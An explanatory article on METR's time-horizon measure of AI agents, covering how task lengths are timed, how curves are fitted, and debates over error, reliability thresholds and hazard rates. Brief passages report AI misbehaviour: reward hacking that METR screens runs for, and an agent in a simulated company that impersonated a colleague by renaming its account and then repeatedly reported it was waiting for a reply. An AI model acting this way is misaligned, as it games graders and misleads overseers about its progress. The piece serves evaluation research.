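# Matching the length of tasks given to AI agents to the length they can sustain

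## What do "time horizon" and "planning horizon" mean?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal instead of giving one answer. Agents finish short tasks more reliably than long ones. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which its predicted success rate falls to a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The planning horizon is a looser idea. It refers to the stretch of dependent steps over which an agent keeps its goal, plan and knowledge of the current state consistent.

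One of the longer tasks in METR's original set involves a Python program that tests trading strategies against past trades. The agent has to make the program about 30 times faster without breaking any of its functions, which requires writing its own CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the task takes eight hours of human work.

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions. In the basic scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used for most models, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. For the trading program, this might mean reading the code, timing it, writing a first kernel, finding that the results no longer match, and looking for the cause. The scaffold also has to keep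 the growing history within the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. The loop ends when the model submits its work or uses up its budget.

Each such attempt is called a run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, describes six independent runs per task, or about 1,000 runs for each model. A program scores every run, which keeps the exercise practical but limits the tasks to those a program can judge. Automatic scoring also makes reward hacking possible, which means getting a good score in a way the task's author did not intend. METR searches the runs for this, partly by hand, before it publishes a figure.

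### Four lengths that people confuse

The eight hours in this example are how long the task takes people. The agent may take much less or much more time, and neither figure determines how often somebody should check the work. Two invented jobs show how much these quantities can differ.

| Quantity | What it measures | A hard bug, fixed | An easy errand, bungled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human completion time | How long a skilled person new to the project needs | 4 hours | 15 minutes |
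| Run length | How long the agent's own run lasts, in steps, tokens or clock time | 20 minutes, 60 commands | 3 hours, 400 commands |
| Planning horizon | The stretch of dependent steps the agent keeps consistent | At least 45 commands, from finding a clue to using it | A handful, after which the agent retries what has already failed |
| Interval between human checks | How long the agent works before a person looks | 20 minutes | 3 hours |

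According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. The paper distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realizes, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A long run can therefore be a sign of trouble, and "our agent worked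 for six hours" is not a useful measure of capability without knowing how long the job needed to take.

The interval between human checks depends on the people and the product as well as the model. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works on each turn. The 99.9th percentile, a duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew smoothly across model releases, and Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust in the tool was one of the reasons. In a passage reproduced on the website Ftrain, Anthropic warns that a figure of about 42 minutes is not directly comparable to a METR horizon of nearly five hours. METR's figure measures task difficulty in an idealized setting with no human interaction, whereas in practice Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt.

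Even a turn is only a rough guide to oversight, because the user may be watching throughout or may be away. A deployer who wants a firmer guarantee can set checkpoints, where a person or a program checks the work before the agent continues. Checkpoints shorten the stretch of unreviewed work but don't change the human completion time of the whole task.

### The planning horizon has no agreed unit

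Researchers use "planning horizon" to mean several different things. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), it is the number of steps an agent is designed to plan before it looks at any results. On well-defined question-answering tasks with data tools, planning the whole job at once and replanning only when needed was about as accurate as planning one step at a time, and it used far fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) instead measures how much of a model's upcoming reasoning researchers can predict from its internal state. For the next two steps, the right continuation was among the five best guesses more than half the time, and the paper concludes that foresight is generally limited.

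Neither term describes how long an agent stays consistent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, comes closer with the term "coherence", which means that an agent's actions keep following one evolving picture of the goal and the plan, without drifting, forgetting earlier commitments or contradicting each other. The survey also distinguishes three properties that the literature tends to conflate: a long horizon is a property of the task, a long context of the model, and long-term memory of the whole system. A scaffold can get an agent through a long task with a small context window by summarizing along the way, though the summaries may omit a detail that matters later. A model with an enormous window may still start every session with no memory of the last one. So a bigger context window does not by itself give an agent a longer planning horizon.

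Experiments suggest that models find it harder to stay consistent over more steps. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) asked models to predict either the next action or the next three, given the results of earlier tool calls, and every model did worse at predicting three. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compared ways of choosing steps on two sets of questions. When the model picked whichever step looked best at the moment, accuracy fell quickly as the answer required more steps. Accuracy fell more slowly when the model looked ahead before choosing. These problems are short, so the results don't measure how an agent performs after hundreds of commands.

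The time horizon can't fill that gap, because it reflects every kind of failure. An agent may keep to a good plan through eight hours' worth of work and still fail because it doesn't know how a graphics processor handles memory. A short planning horizon is only one reason for a short time horizon.

### Why 1,000 one-hour problems are not a 1,000-hour task

METR counts solving 1,000 separate maths problems that need an hour each as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as a 1,000-hour task. It treats searching ten million words of text for a few facts the same way. In both cases a manager could split the work among many people, or many copies of a model, and none of them would need to know what the others had found.

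Mistakes in such work also don't carry over from one problem to the next, so an agent that solves nine in ten one-hour problems will return about 900 correct answers out of the thousand.

METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A mistaken belief in the first hour about where the fault lies can spoil the hours of work that follow, and extra workers help little because each would first have to learn the history. Wang and colleagues make this dependence on earlier work part of their definition, calling a task long-horizon when its outcome depends materially on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. They decline to use any single count of steps, and one of their examples shows why. Runs of a simulated vending business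 exceed 20 million tokens, although the individual decisions are simple.

Human hours are therefore a proxy for how much the parts of a task depend on each other, and a good one only when the work is connected throughout. Much real work is only partly connected. Translating 200 unrelated help pages can be split into 200 short tasks, but a novel is harder to split because names, tone and running jokes have to match across chapters. A deployer can often bring a job within an agent's reach by dividing it, but when the parts depend on each other, someone, possibly the deployer, has to pass information between them.

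### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

METR's chart of horizons over time now reaches many people who don't know how METR made it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's remark that people often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complex. The article covers METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. People still misread the numbers in much the same ways, though the numbers have grown.

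Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), describes a model's 50% time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the model can replace with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how long the work would take a person, so a two-hour horizon does not imply that the model can run unattended for two hours.

The figure also doesn't cover everything a person can do in two hours. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the same model can have a very different horizon in other fields. Kwa reports that follow-up work found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates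 of AI agents?* (2025), values human time as a common measure for comparing very different tasks, but notes that it sometimes matches poorly with how hard a task is for models. They still fail at some simple spatial puzzles, and they quickly finish some jobs that would take a person an extremely long time.

Within software, too, the 50% success rate is an average over tasks on which an agent's reliability varies widely. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. A company that gives such an agent one narrow kind of two-hour job might therefore see it succeed almost always or almost never, and can't predict which from the published average.

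The two hours are the time a capable newcomer, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, would need, and misreading whose hours they are matters most in practice. METR compares the model with a newcomer because its tasks require little prior context. Kwa and colleagues define context as what experienced employees use that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts, such as memory of past bugs, familiarity with the code, and a sense of what the organisation cares about.

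To gauge how much context affects task time, Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. A maintainer fixed one issue, a crash caused by a missing folder, in 5 minutes. A contractor took 81 minutes, and both fixes got full marks. On the issues both groups attempted, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The sample is tiny, but the models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Another issue, adding simple comments across ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed at it in about 30 runs.

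This matters when a team applies a published horizon to its own backlog. If an engineer who knows the code estimates that a job will take an hour, it might be five hours or more on METR's scale, well beyond a two-hour horizon. Insiders' estimates understate the length of tasks for an agent that starts without their context. Good documentation might close some of that gap.

Kwa adds that a model's time horizon does not make every shorter task safe to hand over, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. A deployer needs to know the model's demonstrated horizon, which is the longest task length at which it has met the required success rate on tasks like the deployer's own. This can be far shorter than the headline time horizon.

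A deployer chooses how long a task to give a model, and the model has some horizon for that kind of task even if nobody has measured it. The task may be longer than the model can sustain, in which case the agent goes wrong partway through, possibly with nobody watching. Or the model may be able to sustain longer tasks than its overseers believe, in which case they have planned their tests and safeguards for a weaker system than the one they are running. Limiting agents to their demonstrated horizon is an obvious response to the first danger. Whether it also helps with the second, and how much useful work it prevents, depends on how well anyone can measure the horizon.

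## How is a model's time horizon measured?

To measure a time horizon, METR gives the same tasks to people and to agents and times the people. Building the tasks and paying skilled people to attempt them take most of the effort and introduce most of the uncertainty in the published figures.

### Choosing tasks and timing people

The suite METR relied on for most of 2026 has 228 tasks. HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, supplies 157 of them, and RE-Bench supplies five machine-learning research problems. The other 66 are very short tasks, without which METR could hardly estimate a time horizon for early models such as GPT-2. Task lengths range from about one second to more than 20 hours, and none exceeds 30 hours. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private, which makes it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data.

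Choosing the tasks takes some judgment. Like most benchmark developers, METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Kwa concedes in the note on limitations that this could bias the selection.

METR times professionals with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task.

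METR takes the geometric mean of the human times, counting only successful attempts. For two people, this means multiplying their times and taking the square root. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa estimates that using ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer overall.

METR has no usable human completion time for 29% of the tasks, because nobody tried the task or too few people succeeded. A researcher estimates the length of these tasks instead, sometimes after consulting an expert.

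### Running the agent

METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, to choose a scaffold that suits it and to fix failures unrelated to ability. It then tests the model on a separate, larger set. The agent attempts each task six times, with a limit on tokens and time for each run. In the data that METR analysed in March 2026, eight runs per task were typical.

METR then checks the runs for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR decides their scores. The reviewers also check that the agent had enough tokens to finish. All this takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR skips some models. In May 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon.

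Repeating a task adds less information than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right odds for each task, a model's runs at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. In METR's data, this happens 83% of the time. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so extra runs can't make up for a shortage of tasks.

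### From passes and failures to a horizon

For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success, S, on a task that takes people a time t:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the success curve crosses the 50% line, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so S is 1/2 whatever the value of b.

METR writes this in an equivalent form, as a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) in the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling is an equal step, so going from 5 minutes to 10 minutes counts as much as going from 5 hours to 10 hours. The odds of failure against success are (t/h)^b, so each doubling of the task length multiplies them by 2^b.

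METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the month before, imply an h of about 12 hours and a b of about 0.6. The curve then gives a success rate of about 82% on one-hour tasks, 66% on four-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. Each doubling in length raises the odds of failure by about half. Setting S to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/b), or about 70 minutes here. The 80% horizon is calculated from the same h and b, and Kwa warns against treating it as an independent measurement.

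Opus 4.6 fails some very easy tasks and solves some of the hardest in the suite, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the longest task it can complete is 12 hours long, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes the figures, describes the horizon that way in passing.

METR fits the curve by finding the values of h and b that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. Many tasks are variants of each other, so METR sorts the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

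METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap. It randomly samples task families, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and refits the curve to each new sample. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. This interval shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks were in the suite, but it treats every human time as exact and so omits one of the larger sources of error.

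### The published horizons

Kwa and colleagues published the first results in March 2025, in a version of their paper titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the time, had reached about an hour. The 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter and followed a similar trend. METR does not use release dates to fit the curves, so the growth appears only when it plots each horizon against the model's release date. An exponential trend fitted those points much better than a straight line.

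In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though this comparison reused the old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024.

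When METR measured the same models with the new tasks, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to more than three and a half hours. METR had also moved its tests to different software, but it attributes most of the changes in the estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

METR then found that a penalty term in its fitting had made all the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting this mistake in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note by METR researcher Alexander Barry.

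| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | – |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 41 min (58 min to 2 h 50 min) | 20 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) | 20 min |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9 min) | – |

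The rows are not perfectly comparable. The figures for Opus 4.6 include the March correction, and the other 50% figures date from the January release. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, lists the 80% horizons for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and o3. Those come from the original suite, so dividing one column by the other would exaggerate the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

The newest models are missing because the suite could no longer measure them well. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Barry later pointed out that this early version seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic released in April.

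The November 2026 update from Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, it found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The original chart showed time horizons doubling every seven months, not every four as the article says. Four months fits the models released since 2023.

### Running out of hard tasks

To find where a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs plenty of tasks at which the model mostly fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. Version 1.1 doubled the number of longer tasks, which helped lower the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are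 estimates.

Opus 4.6 was released a few weeks later and solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's David Rein insisted that the organisation meant it when it called the result "extremely noisy".

The fit still produces a number in such a case, but easy tasks heavily influence it. Barry demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The logistic curve allows almost no failures on trivial tasks, so when a model fails a few, the fit makes the whole curve shallower. With no tasks above 30 hours to constrain it, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length.

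Barry also fitted other reasonable curves to the same data. Their estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. The estimates for most other models varied less, because more of the tasks were too hard for them.

By June the problem was worse. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper bound on its capabilities, but could not get one. It would have needed more hard tasks to set a bound from testing alone. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, relying partly on information from Anthropic. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could write enough similar new software tasks to measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year.

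The November suite's longer tasks raise this ceiling, but they probably do less about the missing human times. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates. Timing people was already very expensive when the tasks took hours, and it would cost far more for tasks that take weeks. The title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". The old suite barely had tasks on both sides of a 20-hour 50% horizon. The new suite would have tasks on both sides of a horizon of several days, but their lengths would still depend largely on expert judgment.

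### Errors in the human times

Those judgments can be very inaccurate. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Barry measured how large such errors usually are. Barry compared the times of people who had done the same task and found that about 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of the true length. Barry also compared estimates with the times of people METR timed afterwards, and about 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four.

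Errors like these don't average out among the longest tasks, since some tasks are in that group only because somebody overestimated how long they take. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models, which depend most on the longest tasks.

To gauge the effect of noise in the human times, Barry added more, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25 to 40%. The method is shaky, and Barry can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

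METR leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if a skilled person works on a task for six hours without solving it, the task probably takes more than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong on November 29, included the failed attempts, and the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

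ErnestScribbler also estimated how uncertainty in the human times affects the models' horizons. If the errors are random, the confidence intervals widen by only 14%, but a systematic error matters much more. If METR's contractors were all faster or slower than the people a reader has in mind, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. METR's contractors are skilled, but Kwa expects that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Every model's horizon would be shorter if measured by those engineers' times.

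The estimate also depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. Barry considers this the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction, although the published intervals do include it. When Barry left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench problems, on which the model had improved sharply over its predecessor. Barry attributes the drop to the small number of tasks involved. Memorized answers could also explain it, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorization.

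Targeted training could also distort the measure because the suite has so few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that decided the results for the leading models of 2025. Most were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning problems, which AI companies already train on heavily. Solving one or two more of these tasks would have raised a model's horizon noticeably.

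### Is every tenfold increase the same?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve, instead of a straight line, to the relation between that difficulty and the logarithm of human time.

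The relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people half an hour is only slightly harder for AI than one that takes them a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

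Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's method did on every score they tried. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of those models' horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the flat stretch gives little reason to doubt the recent figures in the table above.

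Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks beyond 30 hours. If difficulty flattens out again between, say, one week and one month, a small improvement could extend a model's horizon across that whole stretch. If difficulty steepens, horizons could stall even as models keep getting better. They published this warning in October 2026, a month before METR extended its suite into that range.

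### The trend is firmer than the level

If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time does not change. This is the main reason to trust the trend more than any single horizon estimate. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, including those that shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about five months.

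Nguyen and Fithian's work also supports the trend. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and their model gives each AI an ability score that, after simple rescaling, matches METR's published horizon almost perfectly. METR's horizons therefore seem to track a general ability at these tasks, even where the conversion into human minutes is inaccurate.

The level of a model's time horizon is much less certain. Opus 4.6's horizon ranges from about five to 12 hours depending on the choices Barry tried, and counting failed human attempts would raise it. Kwa admits to having no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat safer, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but Kwa still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

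Errors that grow with task length could distort the trend itself. Most of the longest tasks have no human timings, so if METR's estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, the chart would overstate or understate the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. If it did, the listed times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. Either problem could matter over a single year, but neither is likely to matter much over the whole period since 2019, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000.

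The recent pace is less certain than the long-run one. Version 1.1 gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, and changing the task suite alone shortened the estimate by a month. We can safely conclude that horizons on software tasks have grown exponentially for years and have lately doubled faster than every seven months. It is harder to tell whether they now double every three months or every five.

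Extrapolation is even less reliable. Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable growth models to the version 1.1 data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

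## How much does the horizon shrink when failures must be rare?

An agent with a 50% time horizon of 10 hours fails about half of its 10-hour tasks. Few people would accept that failure rate for work such as payroll, so a deployer needs to know how much shorter tasks must be for the agent to succeed 80%, 95% or 99% of the time. For 80% success, tasks can be a few hours long at most. For 99%, the limit could be nine minutes or half a minute, depending on which formula one fits to the same test results.

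### From 50% to 99%

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far, with the stretch measured in human time. If it never changes, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of 10 hours gets through the first 10 hours' worth of work half the time, and through the next 10 hours' worth in half of those cases. Its chance of success on a task of t hours is

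S(t) = 2^(−t/10)

To find the horizon for a required success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and take logarithms:

t = 10 × log₂(1/p)

For p = 0.8, log₂(1.25) is about 0.32, so the 80% horizon is 3.2 hours.

METR's logistic curve starts from the same 10 hours but has a second number, the slope b. Setting 1/(1 + (t/h)^b) equal to p and solving for t gives

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b)

A slope of 0.8 is realistic. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fits almost exactly this slope to METR's results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

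| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve, b = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 h | 10 h |
| 80% | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 46 min |
| 90% | 1 h 31 min | 38 min |
| 95% | 44 min | 15 min |
| 99% | 9 min | 2 min |
| 99.9% | 52 s | 6 s |

The two columns diverge because failure rates on short tasks change differently with length under the two formulas. Under a constant hazard, the failure rate on short tasks is roughly proportional to their length, so a tenfold cut in failures requires tasks a tenth as long. On the logistic curve, the failure rate on short tasks is roughly (t/h)^0.8, so the same cut requires tasks about 18 times shorter. Beyond the 50% horizon, the logistic curve instead gives the higher success rate. A 40-hour task succeeds 25% of the time on the logistic curve and 6% of the time under a constant hazard.

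Most of the evidence comes from tasks that models solve only some of the time, where the two curves are close together. The 99% row is an extrapolation from those tasks.

### Ord's half-life, and why he gave it up

Toby Ord argued for a constant hazard in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He models a long task as a series of subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole task. If every minute of human work carries the same independent risk of failure, the success rate falls exponentially with length, and the result is the same whether an hour's work is treated as one subtask or six. Doubling the length squares the success rate. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

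The formula has one free parameter, one fewer than METR's, and Ord found that it fitted METR's 2025 results about as well. It implies that the 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 25% as long (15 minutes against 59), and the difference from the prediction is within the noise. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human completion times from models' performance, also found a ratio of about a third (40 minutes against two hours). Newer models fit the pattern less well. The slopes Zhao reports imply that the 80% horizon is about 18% as long as the 50% horizon for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 10% as long for Claude Opus 4.6, although the last slope is unreliable because METR's suite has too few hard tasks.

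Ord calculated that, if the hazard is constant and horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. At the faster pace of 131 days per doubling, the lag is a little over two years. On the logistic curve with b = 0.8, it is about three years, provided the slope stays the same as models improve.

People did not follow the half-life rule. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under a constant hazard, they would have succeeded less than 1% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord gives 6% instead of less than 1%, but that halves the rate once for every doubling of the task length instead of once every hour and a half. The correct figure makes his point stronger.) Perhaps people are better at repairing earlier mistakes, or perhaps the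 data mixed stronger and weaker people, and the stronger ones accounted for most of the successes on long tasks.

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting a Weibull curve, which medical statisticians use for survival times:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the overall scale and k determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. At k = 0.6 it drops by about a quarter with each doubling of the time worked. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less at every stage, but their k was no lower.

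This led Ord to concede, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published that February, that agents probably don't have a half-life. He was persuaded because k fell on the same side of 1 for every model, not by the improved fit alone, since a curve with an extra parameter will always fit better. With k at 0.6, our 10-hour agent would have an 80% horizon of an hour and a half and a 99% horizon of 31 seconds. It would also succeed on 20% of 40-hour tasks, instead of 6%.

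Ord's revision made agents look better on very long tasks and worse on short ones, but it didn't settle which curve to use for short tasks. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and the logistic curve fitted the other seven better. Yet Ord notes that the Weibull fit puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds its mechanism more plausible, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

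### A curve over many tasks cannot show the hazard within one

Ord took a falling hazard to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. If that is right, people can place some trust in an agent that has got through the first few hours, whereas a rising hazard would mean that they need to watch the last hours most closely.

Zhao replied in November 2026 that METR's curve can't support this reading, because each point on it comes from different tasks, and nobody observed the same task at two lengths. Suppose, for example, that every task has a constant risk of failure per hour of human work, and that this risk is 1% for half of all tasks and 50% for the other half.

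| Task length | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved | Apparent hazard per hour since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 99% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 hours | 98% | 25% | 62% | 17% |
| 4 hours | 96% | 6% | 51% | 9% |
| 8 hours | 92% | 0.4% | 46% | 2% |

The apparent hazard calculated from the combined success rate falls from 25% an hour to 2%, even though the agent doesn't grow steadier with time in any task. At one hour, the hard tasks account for nearly all the failures. By eight hours, the agent almost never succeeds on them, so any further decline in the success rate comes from the easy tasks.

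Zhao proves that a mixture of constant-hazard tasks can exactly reproduce any logistic curve whose slope b is at most 1. Published figures are enough to check the slope, because b is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. In Zhao's family of models, a hazard that rises within every task can also produce the same curve if the tasks differ enough. Mixing tasks can make the hazard appear to fall more than it does, but can't make it appear to rise more. The curve therefore sets only a lower limit on k within a task, and a Weibull fit of k = 0.6 is compatible with a true value of 0.6, 1 or 2.

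Ord noted this difficulty himself in a footnote to his 2025 paper, where he wrote that averaging tasks with different constant hazards produces a falling hazard. He does not return to it in his 2026 post.

### What repeated runs add

Running the agent twice on the same task helps, because both attempts face the same difficulty. In the example above, the chance that two runs of a 4-hour task both succeed is 96% × 96% for an easy task and 6% × 6% for a hard one, which averages to 46%. A single run on 8-hour tasks has exactly the same success rate, because with a constant hazard, two 4-hour runs carry the same total risk as one 8-hour run. This holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks.

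If the hazard falls during each task, the early hours are the most dangerous. Two 4-hour runs go through those hours twice, so the chance that both succeed is lower than the chance that a single 8-hour run does. If the hazard rises, two 4-hour runs avoid the dangerous late hours, and the chance that both succeed is higher. To tell which is happening, one can find the length at which a single run succeeds as often as two shorter runs both do, and check whether it is more or less than twice the length of each shorter run. Zhao expresses the ratio of the two lengths as 2^(1/k), where 1/k is greater than one for a falling hazard and less than one for a rising hazard.

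Zhao applied this test to the individual runs behind METR's figures. No model's 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above one, so the data contain no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. In METR's original data, the five strongest models (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) had intervals entirely below one, even when Zhao compared only runs launched in separate batches. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54). At that estimate, two runs at a one-hour task would both succeed about as often as a single run at a task of an hour and a quarter, rather than the two hours implied by a constant hazard.

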